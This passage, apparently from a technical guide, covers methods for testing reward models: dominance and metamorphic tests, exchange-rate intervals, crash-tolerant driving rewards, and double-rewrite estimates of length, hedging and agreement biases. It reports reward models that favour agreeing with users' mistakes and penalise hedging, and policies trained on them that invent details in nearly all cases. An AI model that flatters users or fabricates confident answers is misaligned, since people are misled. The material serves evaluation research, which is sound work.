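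A single dominance question is also a poor filter, since someone who answers at random passes it half the time. In *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, Jonker, Roudijk and Maas (2022) compared dominant and repeated questions against root likelihood, the typical probability that the fitted model gives to a person's actual choices. Both types of question were considerably worse than root likelihood at identifying unreliable respondents in all but one scenario.

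These objections mostly concern noise in human answers. An ordinary reward model is deterministic, so it gives the same answer to the same pair every time, and nobody needs to estimate how many failures to expect from inattention. A single failure proves that the model is wrong on that pair, provided the developer has confirmed that one option really is better in every respect. The study with the 21% failure rate shows why this check is needed. An edit that makes a statement false might also make it more specific or more polite, just as Ryan's respondents took a higher price as a sign of higher quality.

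The findings about people apply directly to the labels. *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (Johnson, Yang and Reed, 2019) found that researchers could run several validity checks on most of 55 datasets, even where the survey was not designed for them. A developer can likewise search the training comparisons for pairs in which the labeller chose the dominated option. Pairs with a dominant option are common when there are few attributes. Bliemer and colleagues calculate that they make up 56% of all possible pairs with three attributes at three levels each, and 38% with four attributes. A high failure rate for one labeller is a reason to ask that person about it before deleting anything.

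Dominated pairs can also distort the weights if they are in the training data. Tervonen and colleagues used each study's fitted weights to predict how many people would choose the dominated option. Significantly fewer people than predicted chose it in seven of the 14 pairs they could analyse, and more did in only two. In one study, 5% of people chose it, compared with a predicted 37%. People evidently make fewer mistakes when a choice is easy, whereas the usual formula applies the same amount of noise to every choice.

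Suppose people's difficult choices imply a collision weight of −1, but 98 of 100 labellers avoid the collision when the trips are otherwise identical. Fitting the weight to those easy pairs alone would give −3.9. Bliemer and colleagues recommend either leaving such pairs out or letting the amount of noise vary with how dominant the better option is. In confounded data, a few of these pairs are still valuable because they determine the weight's sign, but they are a poor guide to its size.

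### Automated tests for models that score text

Writing test pairs by hand is slow, and text has no fixed list of attributes to vary. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, makes these tests easier to automate. The tester specifies how the score should change when the text changes in a known way, without needing to know the correct score for either version. The score should move in a particular direction in some tests, including dominance tests, and stay the same in others. *EST-PRM* (2026), for example, alters chains of reasoning without affecting their correctness, so any rise in the score is unjustified.

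A fixed set of edits doesn't suit every scorer, because adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) therefore had an AI agent design the tests for each scorer. The agent starts from six general requirements, including monotonicity, robustness and calibration. It reads the scorer's instructions, code and some sample inputs, then lists the abilities the scorer needs. It then writes recipes that each pair an edit with its expected effect, and generates test cases from each recipe.

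In one toxicity test, the original text neutrally describes a neighbourhood energy programme. The edited version adds a remark that the local residents' association works at the level of a daycare room and should get its documents in large print with pictures. It contains no swearing, but it is clearly more insulting. The expected relation is

S_edited ≥ S_original − ε

where S is the toxicity score and ε allows for random variation, since a language model used as a judge may score the same text differently each time. This relation catches a scorer that finds the insult less toxic. It doesn't catch one that ignores the insult, because equal scores pass. A test for a reward model should also require a minimum change.

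Ludwick and Hsiao then checked the tests with three votes from another language model, GPT-5.2, on whether the recipe suited the scorer, whether the edited text contained the requested change, and whether the expected effect applied to that text. They sampled ten cases per suitable recipe and kept the recipe if at least six passed every check. The table compares the results with those of Dev and colleagues' system, which uses a fixed set of recipes. Both systems tested the same five scorers, which measure faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity.

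| Recipes, counted separately for each scorer | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Suited to the scorer | 108 | 25 |
| Kept after checking the cases | 77 | 21 |
| Found at least one fault | 31 | 10 |

A similar share of proposals survived, at 58% and 60%, so SANE's advantage came from having more suitable ideas. SANE found faults in all five scorers, while the fixed recipes found none in the scorers for professionalism and toxicity. About 29% of the cases generated from suitable SANE recipes did not clearly contain the requested change, so without the checks, many apparent sign errors would have been faults in the tests.

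Pass rates on SANE's faithfulness tests also tracked how well judges performed on human-labelled summaries. Across 11 language models, the rank correlation was 0.85, compared with 0.10 for the fixed recipes. SANE had 165 valid cases and the fixed recipes had 55, which may explain part of the gap. Ludwick and Hsiao could not make this comparison for the other four criteria. They also used GPT-5.2 instead of people to validate the tests, and they counted a recipe as finding a fault if even one valid case failed, so some of the 31 reported faults may be false alarms.

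Each of SANE's scorers measures one quality, so the expected direction is fairly clear. A general reward model combines many qualities, and the expected direction can depend on the prompt, as it does for false statements in fiction. The same method can work for general reward models if every recipe specifies which prompts it applies to.

### Pairs that dominance cannot decide

A reward model can pass every dominance test and still lead to terrible choices. In the earlier example of a car that would crash to save five minutes, the reward model has both signs right, so it passes whatever speeds and numbers of collisions are tested. A slower trip without a crash is safer than a faster trip with one but takes longer, so neither dominates. Staying parked doesn't dominate a trip that ends in a crash either, because the parked car makes no progress.

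When outcomes differ in many attributes, almost every comparison involves a tradeoff. If two outcomes differ in 20 attributes, and each attribute is independently equally likely to favor either outcome, the chance that one outcome is better in all of them is 2·(½)²⁰, or about one in 500,000. For the remaining pairs, the right answer depends on how much of one attribute people would give up for another, which can't be determined from the signs alone.

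## Measuring what the model will trade for what

To find implausible tradeoffs, a developer measures the model's exchange rates and compares them with the range that people would accept.

### Reading a rate from a linear model

With the earlier weights of −1 per collision and +0.05 per saved minute, the exchange rate is 20 saved minutes per collision. A policy trained on this model will act on that rate. But both weights are estimates, so the people who made the comparisons may have a different rate in mind. An interval around the estimated rate shows how precisely the data determine it.

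Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, recommends a method that E. C. Fieller published in 1940. It tests each possible rate ρ by computing

T(ρ) = (a − ρb) / √(σ_a² − 2ρσ_ab + ρ²σ_b²)

where a is the size of the collision penalty, b is the weight on a saved minute, σ_a and σ_b are their standard errors, and σ_ab is the covariance of the two estimates. If ρ is the true rate, a − ρb should be close to zero. With a reasonably large sample, the 95% interval contains every ρ for which T lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

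Suppose the standard errors are 0.25 for the collision and 0.01 for the minute, with no covariance. The interval then runs from 9.5 to 38 minutes. If people say they would accept a collision only to save at least 50 minutes, their answer conflicts with the comparisons, since T(50) is −2.7. More data of the same kind probably won't resolve the conflict, so the developer should look for confounding, or for labellers who overlooked collisions.

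### When the denominator may be zero

Now suppose few comparisons differ in travel time, so the standard error for a saved minute is 0.03. The weight of 0.05 is then only 1.7 standard errors from zero, and we can no longer rule out that a saved minute is worth nothing. If it is worth nothing, no number of saved minutes could offset a collision, so the rate has no upper limit. Fieller's method returns every rate above 7.1 minutes and every rate below −112, though a negative rate would mean that people dislike saving time. If the collision weight were also very uncertain, the method might not exclude any rate.

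*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) cites an economic study of Norway in which the 95% interval for a ratio of two regression coefficients ran from zero to infinity.

The delta method, a common method that always gives a finite interval, treats the ratio as a roughly linear function of the two weights. Here it gives −5 to 45 minutes, which excludes a rate of 100 minutes even though the data are compatible with it. Franz cites proofs that any method that never gives an unbounded interval can miss the true ratio far more often than its confidence level implies. In simulations, *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) found this problem with the delta method even in fairly large samples, and the output gives no sign of it. The ordinary bootstrap did better in those simulations, but it can't give an unbounded interval either.

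A simple remedy is to invert the ratio. The collision weight is four standard errors from zero, so the rate in collisions per minute has a finite interval, from −0.009 to 0.14. This interval contains the same information but is easier to read, with a saved minute worth at most 0.14 collisions. The developer can also test the 50-minute limit. T(50) is now −1.0, so the data can't show whether people's rate is above or below 50 minutes, and the developer needs more comparisons that differ in travel time. Reporting only the rates with finite intervals would be a mistake. Franz warns that intervals selected this way can be wrong much more often than 5% of the time.

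### Indifference points in nonlinear models

A neural reward model has no fixed weights to divide, so the developer has to measure the rate from its scores. One way is to take two trips, one with a collision and one without, and shorten the one with the collision until both get the same score. The time saved is then the indifference point. If the trip with the collision scores lower when it saves 10 minutes and higher when it saves 50, the developer tries 30 and keeps halving the range. Ten halvings narrow the range to about two seconds.

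The scores may match at more than one point, so a coarse grid of values is worth scoring first. They may also never match. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that the relation between a response's length and its reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A little more text might make up for an error in a 30-token answer, but perhaps no amount would in a 300-token answer. Reports of a measured rate should therefore include its starting point, and "no indifference point" is a valid result.

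*Utility Engineering* (2025) measured the exchange rates implied by language models' own choices. For each good, such as lives in a particular country, the researchers fitted a curve in which value rises with the logarithm of the quantity, then calculated which quantities of two goods had equal value. GPT-4o's choices implied a much lower value for lives in the United States than in China, and a lower value for lives in China than in Pakistan. Such rates may not be stable, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries. Developers should therefore measure a reward model's rates on several kinds of prompt, or several kinds of road if the model scores driving.

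### Published driving rewards that accept crashes

Some outcomes, such as a completed trip or a crash, either happen or don't, so a developer can vary their probability instead of their amount. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published, hand-designed reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail. They could test nine of the ten rewards, but not the tenth, because a collision appeared to be impossible in that task.

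They first compared a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway with leaving the car parked. Presumably everyone involved would rather leave it parked, but seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by the same amount as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. The collision penalty has the right sign, but a crash halfway along a 1 km route still scores 501, while staying parked scores 0.

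For the other two rewards, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the indifference point satisfies

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a drive. Suppose a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a success 10. Then p = 0.25, or one success for every three crashes. To convert this into a distance, they count p/(1 − p) successful trips per crash and add half a trip for the drive that crashes halfway:

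km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × path length

On a 1 km path, this gives (1/3 + 0.5) × 1 = 0.83 km per crash. Under this reward, any car that covers more than 0.83 km per crash should drive.

One of the two real rewards was for crossing an intersection. It gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision, and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Waiting until the 20-second limit therefore scores −1, a 4-second crossing scores 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. Crossing and waiting have the same expected reward when the probability of a safe crossing, p, is 0.835, so the indifference point is about five successful crossings per crash. With a 20-metre path, that is 0.11 km per crash. The other reward, for driving through crowds, has its indifference point at 1.02 km per crash.

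For comparison, the researchers estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16–17 by multiplying the overall rate for that age group, the highest of any, by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers. These estimates depend on assumed speeds and path lengths, and the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap.

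The indifference point was one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues proposed:

| Check | What indicates a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of measuring outcomes |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from a clear human consensus |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people do |
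| Learnable loopholes | The trained policy repeats bad behaviour that the reward encourages |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attributes | Two attributes count the same harm |
| Trial-and-error design | Engineers adjusted the reward until the policy looked right |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as the time step or when a drive ends |

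A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the other checks is only a warning. Thirteen of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and all eight teams that described their design process relied on trial and error.

Knox and colleagues propose the same checks for learned rewards, because there is no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the true one. They did not test any learned rewards, so their results don't show how often such rewards penalize crashes too little.

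The gamble test suits learned rewards because multiplying all totals by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each total, leaves p unchanged. Adding a constant to every time step does change p, since a parked car accumulates the constant over more steps than a car that crashes. If the intersection reward were lower by 0.2 per step, staying parked would score −21 and the crash −12.1, so the crash would score higher. Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine this constant, so a developer who trained the reward on them has to set it by other means before the test is meaningful.

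One objection to heavy crash penalties is that they could stop a car from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives. Developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that this is practical. Even so, the objection is about training and doesn't justify a lenient penalty in the final reward.

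### Where the acceptable range comes from

Judging a rate implausible requires an acceptable range, which the developer should write down before measuring the model, as with the expected directions. Human crash rates provide one limit, since few people would accept a car that crashes more often than a drunk teenager. Government valuations of risk provide another. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, raising the risk of one death by one in a million costs $11.60, so a reward model that accepts this risk for a benefit worth $1 is out of range. The figure applies to small changes in risk, not to the life of a known person. The range also needs an upper limit, because a car that would give up 10,000 hours to avoid a scrape would never drive anywhere.

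People will disagree about the range, since passengers gain from a faster trip while pedestrians bear part of the risk. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied where such disagreements come from by having 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. With two judges excluded for severe position bias, judges that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. The attribute weights that best explained each judge's choices were stable across different parts of the data but differed between judges. In a small test with seven people and 21 disputed cases, raters agreed on attributes 93% of the time and on the better response 58% of the time.

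Many disagreements are therefore about how much of one quality to trade for another, and more careful labelling won't remove them. Factual accuracy is a partial exception. Judges that preferred different responses agreed on which was more accurate only 64% of the time, so when they seem to disagree about how much an error matters, they may actually disagree about whether there is an error.

If the groups' ranges overlap, the developer can require a rate inside the overlap. For example, if passengers accept anything from 30 to 200 minutes per collision and residents accept 100 to 1,000, both accept 100 to 200. If the ranges don't overlap, averaging gives an answer that depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If one group's rate is 10 minutes per collision and another's is 1,000, the average is 505 minutes, but averaging the same rates in collisions per minute gives the equivalent of about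 20 minutes per collision. The geometric mean is 100 minutes either way, and *Utility Engineering* uses it to combine rates across models, but both groups may reject the result. A named person then has to decide and record the disagreement. The developer could also use separate rewards for different regions, which Knox and colleagues suggest may be ideal because driving cultures differ.

### Asking people about tradeoffs directly

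Ordinary comparisons may contain little information about the tradeoff rates that matter, so several research groups choose the questions deliberately. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat every possible set of weights in a linear model as a point in space. When a person prefers one outcome to another, the program discards all weights that would reverse that ranking. The remaining weights form the admissible region. The program then generates a new pair of outcomes whose dividing plane passes through the centre of that region, so either answer removes a large part of it.

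The number of questions grows in proportion to n·log(nR/ε), where n is the number of attributes, R is the size of the starting region, and ε is the acceptable error. Two attributes require very few questions. Suppose a collision is as bad as a delay of between 1 and 1,000 minutes. The program first asks whether the person would accept a collision to save 32 minutes, the geometric midpoint. If not, the range becomes 32 to 1,000, and the next question uses 178 minutes. After five answers, the upper end of the range is only 1.24 times the lower end.

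A developer can also use the region to test an existing model. If the fitted weights are outside it, the model contradicts at least one of the person's answers.

Shi and Knox present the method without an experiment, and human error could be a serious problem for it. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 59%. One wrong answer can permanently discard the true weights, and the mistake won't show up as a contradiction because the program never asks about a tradeoff that earlier answers have settled. People also make more mistakes as the questions get closer to their indifference point. Repeating some early questions would help catch mistakes. The method also assumes by default that no weight is negative, so it can't detect sign errors under that setting.

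Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, also ask for comparisons of imagined outcomes, but the outcomes in each pair differ in at most two attributes, which they expect to make the pairs easier to judge. A pair that differs in two attributes also tests a single exchange rate, such as how many more critical cases are acceptable in return for a looser lockdown. Two language models first draw up a short list of attributes and their likely ranges. A program then generates many imagined outcomes and selects the pair whose ranking varies most across the weights still under consideration.

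The researchers tested this on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC):

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the learned reward orders correctly, and Q is the number it orders wrongly. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the learned reward, and Y₀ counts pairs tied only in the reference ranking. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means complete disagreement.

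In one insulin task, a language model labelled the imagined pairs using a realistic written description of the goals. The resulting reward scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. The method also did better in most of the other tasks but worse in one of the traffic tasks. A program or a language model, rather than people, supplied all the labels, and the tests with programmed labels used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than one person would want to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to judge imagined outcomes that couldn't happen. Using a language model instead has its own risks. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single set of dollar values could explain such models' answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

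*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient (TAC) helps people set reward weights by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. All saw the total reward of each recorded landing, and six also saw the TAC score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but with so few people its size is very uncertain.

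Without ties, TAC is twice the accuracy, minus one, so a score of 0.85 means that 92.5% of pairs are in the right order. It therefore misses the same errors as held-out accuracy unless someone chooses pairs that test the relevant tradeoffs. Muslimani and colleagues leave it to future work to identify which attribute causes a low score.

Reward models can also be trained to maximise a smoothed version of TAC. One experiment in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 fitted the weights on overtaking and collisions to 118 comparisons that favoured cautious driving, and kept all other weights fixed. The collision penalty was 2.4 with the smoothed TAC and 0.8 with the standard loss. Relative to the fixed attributes, a collision therefore counted three times as much with the smoothed TAC, although the comparisons were the same, which shows that exchange rates can depend heavily on the fitting method.

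### Length and flattery against factual errors

The same calculation works for text. The developer introduces one factual error into a correct answer, records how far the score drops, and then adds true but unnecessary sentences until the score recovers. The number of added words is the exchange rate for that prompt. Some prompts will have no indifference point and others will have very large rates, so the median is a better summary than the mean. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports medians for this reason.

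Human judgements can contain implausible tradeoffs before anyone trains a reward model on them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had people and language models compare answers to 40 questions. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate errors. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, so their ratios mean the same thing. The last column below assumes that every word between 50 and 100 adds equally to the rating.

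| Judge | Points lost by halving a 100-word answer | Points lost by one minor factual error | Words that offset the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 121 | 17 | 7 |
| Experts | 133 | 25 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 67 | 9 |
| Claude-1 | 268 | 55 | 10 |

All four groups of judgements imply that fewer than a dozen words make up for a minor error, such as an invented name. The judges differ more on major errors, where the same calculation gives about 34 words for experts but only 9 for crowd workers. A reward model trained on the crowd workers' choices could reproduce their rate and score well on held-out comparisons from the same people.

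These rates are rough. The experts judged only 200 pairs, and the study gives no intervals. The extra words also carried useful detail, so the rate for pure padding could be quite different. Among the 50-word answers, crowd workers rated those with a minor error above the correct ones (1002 against 970), though this may be chance.

Developers can also estimate exchange rates from votes on ordinary answers by adding measured attributes to the Bradley–Terry formula. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where people compare answers about scientific literature, reports a coefficient of 0.155 for citations that support the text and 0.141 for length. One unit of supporting citations is therefore worth 1.1 units of length, though converting this into words per citation requires knowing the scale of each measure. On three other platforms, the length coefficient was between 0.25 and 0.33, so a rate from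 one group of users may not apply to another.

Flattery is harder to count than words, but a developer can count each agreement with a user's mistaken belief as one unit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that public reward models score agreeing with the mistake higher than correcting it on a significant share of prompts. On those prompts, the reward for one agreement is larger than the penalty for the error.

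In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how two small reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, trade off agreement with the user against correctness. Responses that repeated a user's wrong answer scored about the same as responses that didn't, with differences from −0.21 to +0.18 standard deviations. These responses contain both an agreement and an error, so one agreement offset roughly one error. Two larger reward models, used as the reference for quality, scored the same responses 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The comparison used different responses instead of edited copies, so other differences between them may have contributed.

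The researchers also asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. In responses from the untrained policies, the Qwen-based reward model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty. Policies trained on it invented details in 97% to 100% of such cases. Policies trained on the Llama-based reward model did so in 17% to 30%, but they also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Both reward models had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%.

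## Changing one attribute at a time in text

The simplest way to measure how length affects a reward model's scores is to compare the average scores of long and short answers. This can give the wrong result even with unlimited data. Suppose a reward model deducts 2 points for each factual error and ignores length. If the long answers contain 0.5 errors on average and the short ones 1.5, the long answers score 2 points higher on average, and the model appears to favour length. Here the confounding is in the test data, so it can mislead a developer even when the reward model is good.

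The developer needs to know how the score would change if the same answer became longer and nothing else about it changed. Statisticians call the average of this change the average treatment effect (ATE):

ATE = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are two versions of one response, identical except that y₁ has the attribute and y₀ lacks it. Dominance tests use similar pairs but give only a pass or fail. The ATE also measures the size of the effect, and it works for attributes without an expected direction, such as length.

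The average can also cover only the responses that already have the attribute (the ATT, or effect on the treated) or only those that lack it (the ATU, or effect on the untreated). These can differ, since removing detail from a good answer may lower the reward more than adding detail to a poor one raises it. The ATU is the relevant figure if the worry is that a policy will start padding short answers.

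### Rewriting an answer twice

Only one of the two versions usually exists, so someone has to write the other. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give this job to a language model, GPT-4o, with instructions such as to make the answer longer and change nothing else. But GPT-4o does change other things. It corrects typos, for example, even when nobody asks it to. Their method therefore rewrites each answer twice:

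1. Label each original response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Ask the language model to reverse the attribute. This gives the rewritten version.
3. Ask it to reverse the attribute again. This gives the restored version, which matches the original on the attribute.
4. Score the rewritten and restored versions, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

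For each response, the estimated effect δ is therefore

δ = r(restored) − r(rewritten), if the original has the attribute
δ = r(rewritten) − r(restored), if the original lacks it

The ATT is the average of δ over the n₁ responses that have the attribute, and the ATU is the average over the n₀ that lack it. The ATE is the weighted average (n₁·ATT + n₀·ATU)/(n₁ + n₀). None of these calculations uses the original response's score.

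One of the researchers' tests shows why this helps. They added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then measured the effect of the initial vowel on the score, which should be zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the initial vowel but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero.

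The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes follow the same distribution whichever way the language model is changing the attribute. The second is that the reward is a sum,

r = a(x, w, z) + b(x, ξ)

where w is the attribute, z is everything the rewriting leaves alone, and ξ is everything it may change by accident. The expected value of b is then the same for both versions, so it cancels and leaves a(x, 1, z) − a(x, 0, z), which is the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is right on average and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. The proof shows that the method can work, but a developer still has to check whether a particular language model's rewrites come close to meeting the assumptions.

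### How much the second rewrite matters

As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, the difference in averages and the one-rewrite estimate both moved further from zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, a judgment that should not depend on the review's length. They varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. The difference in averages changed greatly, the one-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, and the two-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

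The correction also changes the estimates for real reward models. Across several of the top models on the original RewardBench, the difference in averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of these models was designed to remove biases in another, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, it reduced the length bias less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues suggest that the length bias reported for reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

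They print scores for eight randomly sampled answers from a dataset of everyday questions. A short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.134. Lengthening it raised the score to 0.174, and shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.163. One rewrite therefore gives an effect of +0.040 for length, but two give only +0.010. The averages over all eight answers differ even more:

| Method | Average effect of length | Answers with a positive effect |
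|---|---|---|
| Long originals minus short originals | +0.014 | not applicable |
| Original compared with one rewrite | +0.019 | 8 of 8 |
| Two rewrites compared (RATE) | +0.002 | 5 of 8 |

Eight answers are too few to determine the true effect, and part of the reduction may come from a smaller difference in length. RATE treats length as a yes-or-no attribute, so "shorter" can mean any amount shorter. In the answer about drives, the restored short version explains the first advantage at greater length than the original. If the two rewrites differ less in length than the original and its long version, a reward model that favours length should show a smaller effect. The developer should therefore count the words in both rewrites and report the effect per hundred words, which also makes it easy to compare with the exchange rates in the previous section.

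### Length, hedging and agreement in five reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the model that then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Another is from the team behind RewardBench 2, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. For most tests they used questions with known answers, so they could change an answer's style without changing its correctness. In the table, accuracy is how often a model scores the correct answer above an incorrect one. The last column shows how often a model favors a wrong answer when the user suggests it.

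| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Accuracy lost if the correct answer hedges | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

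The length test used school mathematics problems. The short correct solutions averaged about 170 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the long correct ones 477. DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were similar in length, so its 83.7% accuracy on long solutions comes almost entirely from their length. The four newer models instead favor short solutions, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers. All four would have passed a test that checked only for a preference for long answers.

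Rewarding or penalizing length is not a sign error in itself, since neither is always wrong. The fault is that length affects the score too much relative to correctness. In the AllenAI model, about 300 extra words remove most of the advantage of a correct solution. Part of this penalty could be justified, because an 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the long versions and may have added mistakes. The test also compares rewritten answers with unrewritten ones, so it doesn't correct for the effects of rewriting itself, as a second rewrite would.

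To test hedging, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the answer. This should raise the score of a wrong answer, because a doubtful mistake is better than a confident one. Yet in 19 of 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the model usually scored the confident version higher. With the three Skywork models, the hedged version scored higher only 1% to 24% of the time. This sign error could teach a policy to sound certain when it is wrong.

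A small penalty for hedging is reasonable when the answer is correct, so the sign is right, but the penalty is far too large. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time, so in most cases it penalised hedging more than it penalised a wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer the high label on questions where it can identify the right answer. The rank correlation between the label a model preferred and its ability to identify the right answer was 0.35 for the best model and close to zero for DeBERTa.

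The test of agreement with the user used only questions on which each reward model had scored the correct answer highest. The researchers then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored it above the correct answer in 24% to 63% of cases. In these cases, the reward for agreement has the wrong sign and is large enough to reverse a correct ranking.

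Much of DeBERTa's 63% may not be a preference for agreement, because the model seems to change its ranking whenever the prompt changes. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa chose it only 60% of the time, even though it had chosen it every time without the suggestion. The AllenAI model, by contrast, chose the correct answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it, but still chose the user's answer in 58% of cases when the user was wrong.

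Two further effects should be zero, so an effect in either direction is an error. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depended on whether the correct answer was option A, B, C or D. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions was 28 percentage points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 for the others. Scores also correlated with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. The style result is weaker evidence than the others because it compares different responses instead of altered copies, so a language model whose style scores well may simply write better answers.

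### Effects that people share

A large effect is not necessarily a fault, since people may want it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate five attributes in answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each attribute, four reward models scored 100 pairs, and three people judged each pair.

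The reward models' strongest preference was for the version with a list, which they preferred in 89.5% of pairs. This was also the least worrying preference, because people mostly shared it, and the models disagreed with the majority of the judges in only about 13% of pairs. The preference for longer answers was much weaker, at 60.1%, but matched people's choices less well. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people in more than half the pairs. Across the five attributes, the average correlation between having more of the attribute and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so the models' preference had the wrong sign on average.

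The preference for jargon probably comes from confounding. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. They favoured jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. Jargon in the training data presumably came with something else that people wanted.

The questions here asked for opinions, such as whether modern art is lazy, and people and reward models preferred the more agreeable answer about equally often. This seems to conflict with the results of Fein and colleagues, but agreeing with someone's taste in art is a matter of style, whereas agreeing with a wrong answer in mathematics is an error. A developer should therefore test agreement separately on questions with and without a correct answer. On the opinion questions, language models used as judges preferred the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared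 with about 50% for people.

### Finding attributes that nobody listed

All these tests require someone to name the attribute first. Even a recent repair method, *BiasReducer* (2026), starts from seven named attributes. Two other methods can show developers something they did not think to look for.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find small edits to a pair of responses that would reverse a reward model's preference. For each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness or harmlessness, GPT-4o writes a worse version of the higher-scored response and a better version of the lower-scored one. To keep the changes small, it first finds the words relevant to the attribute and then edits around them.

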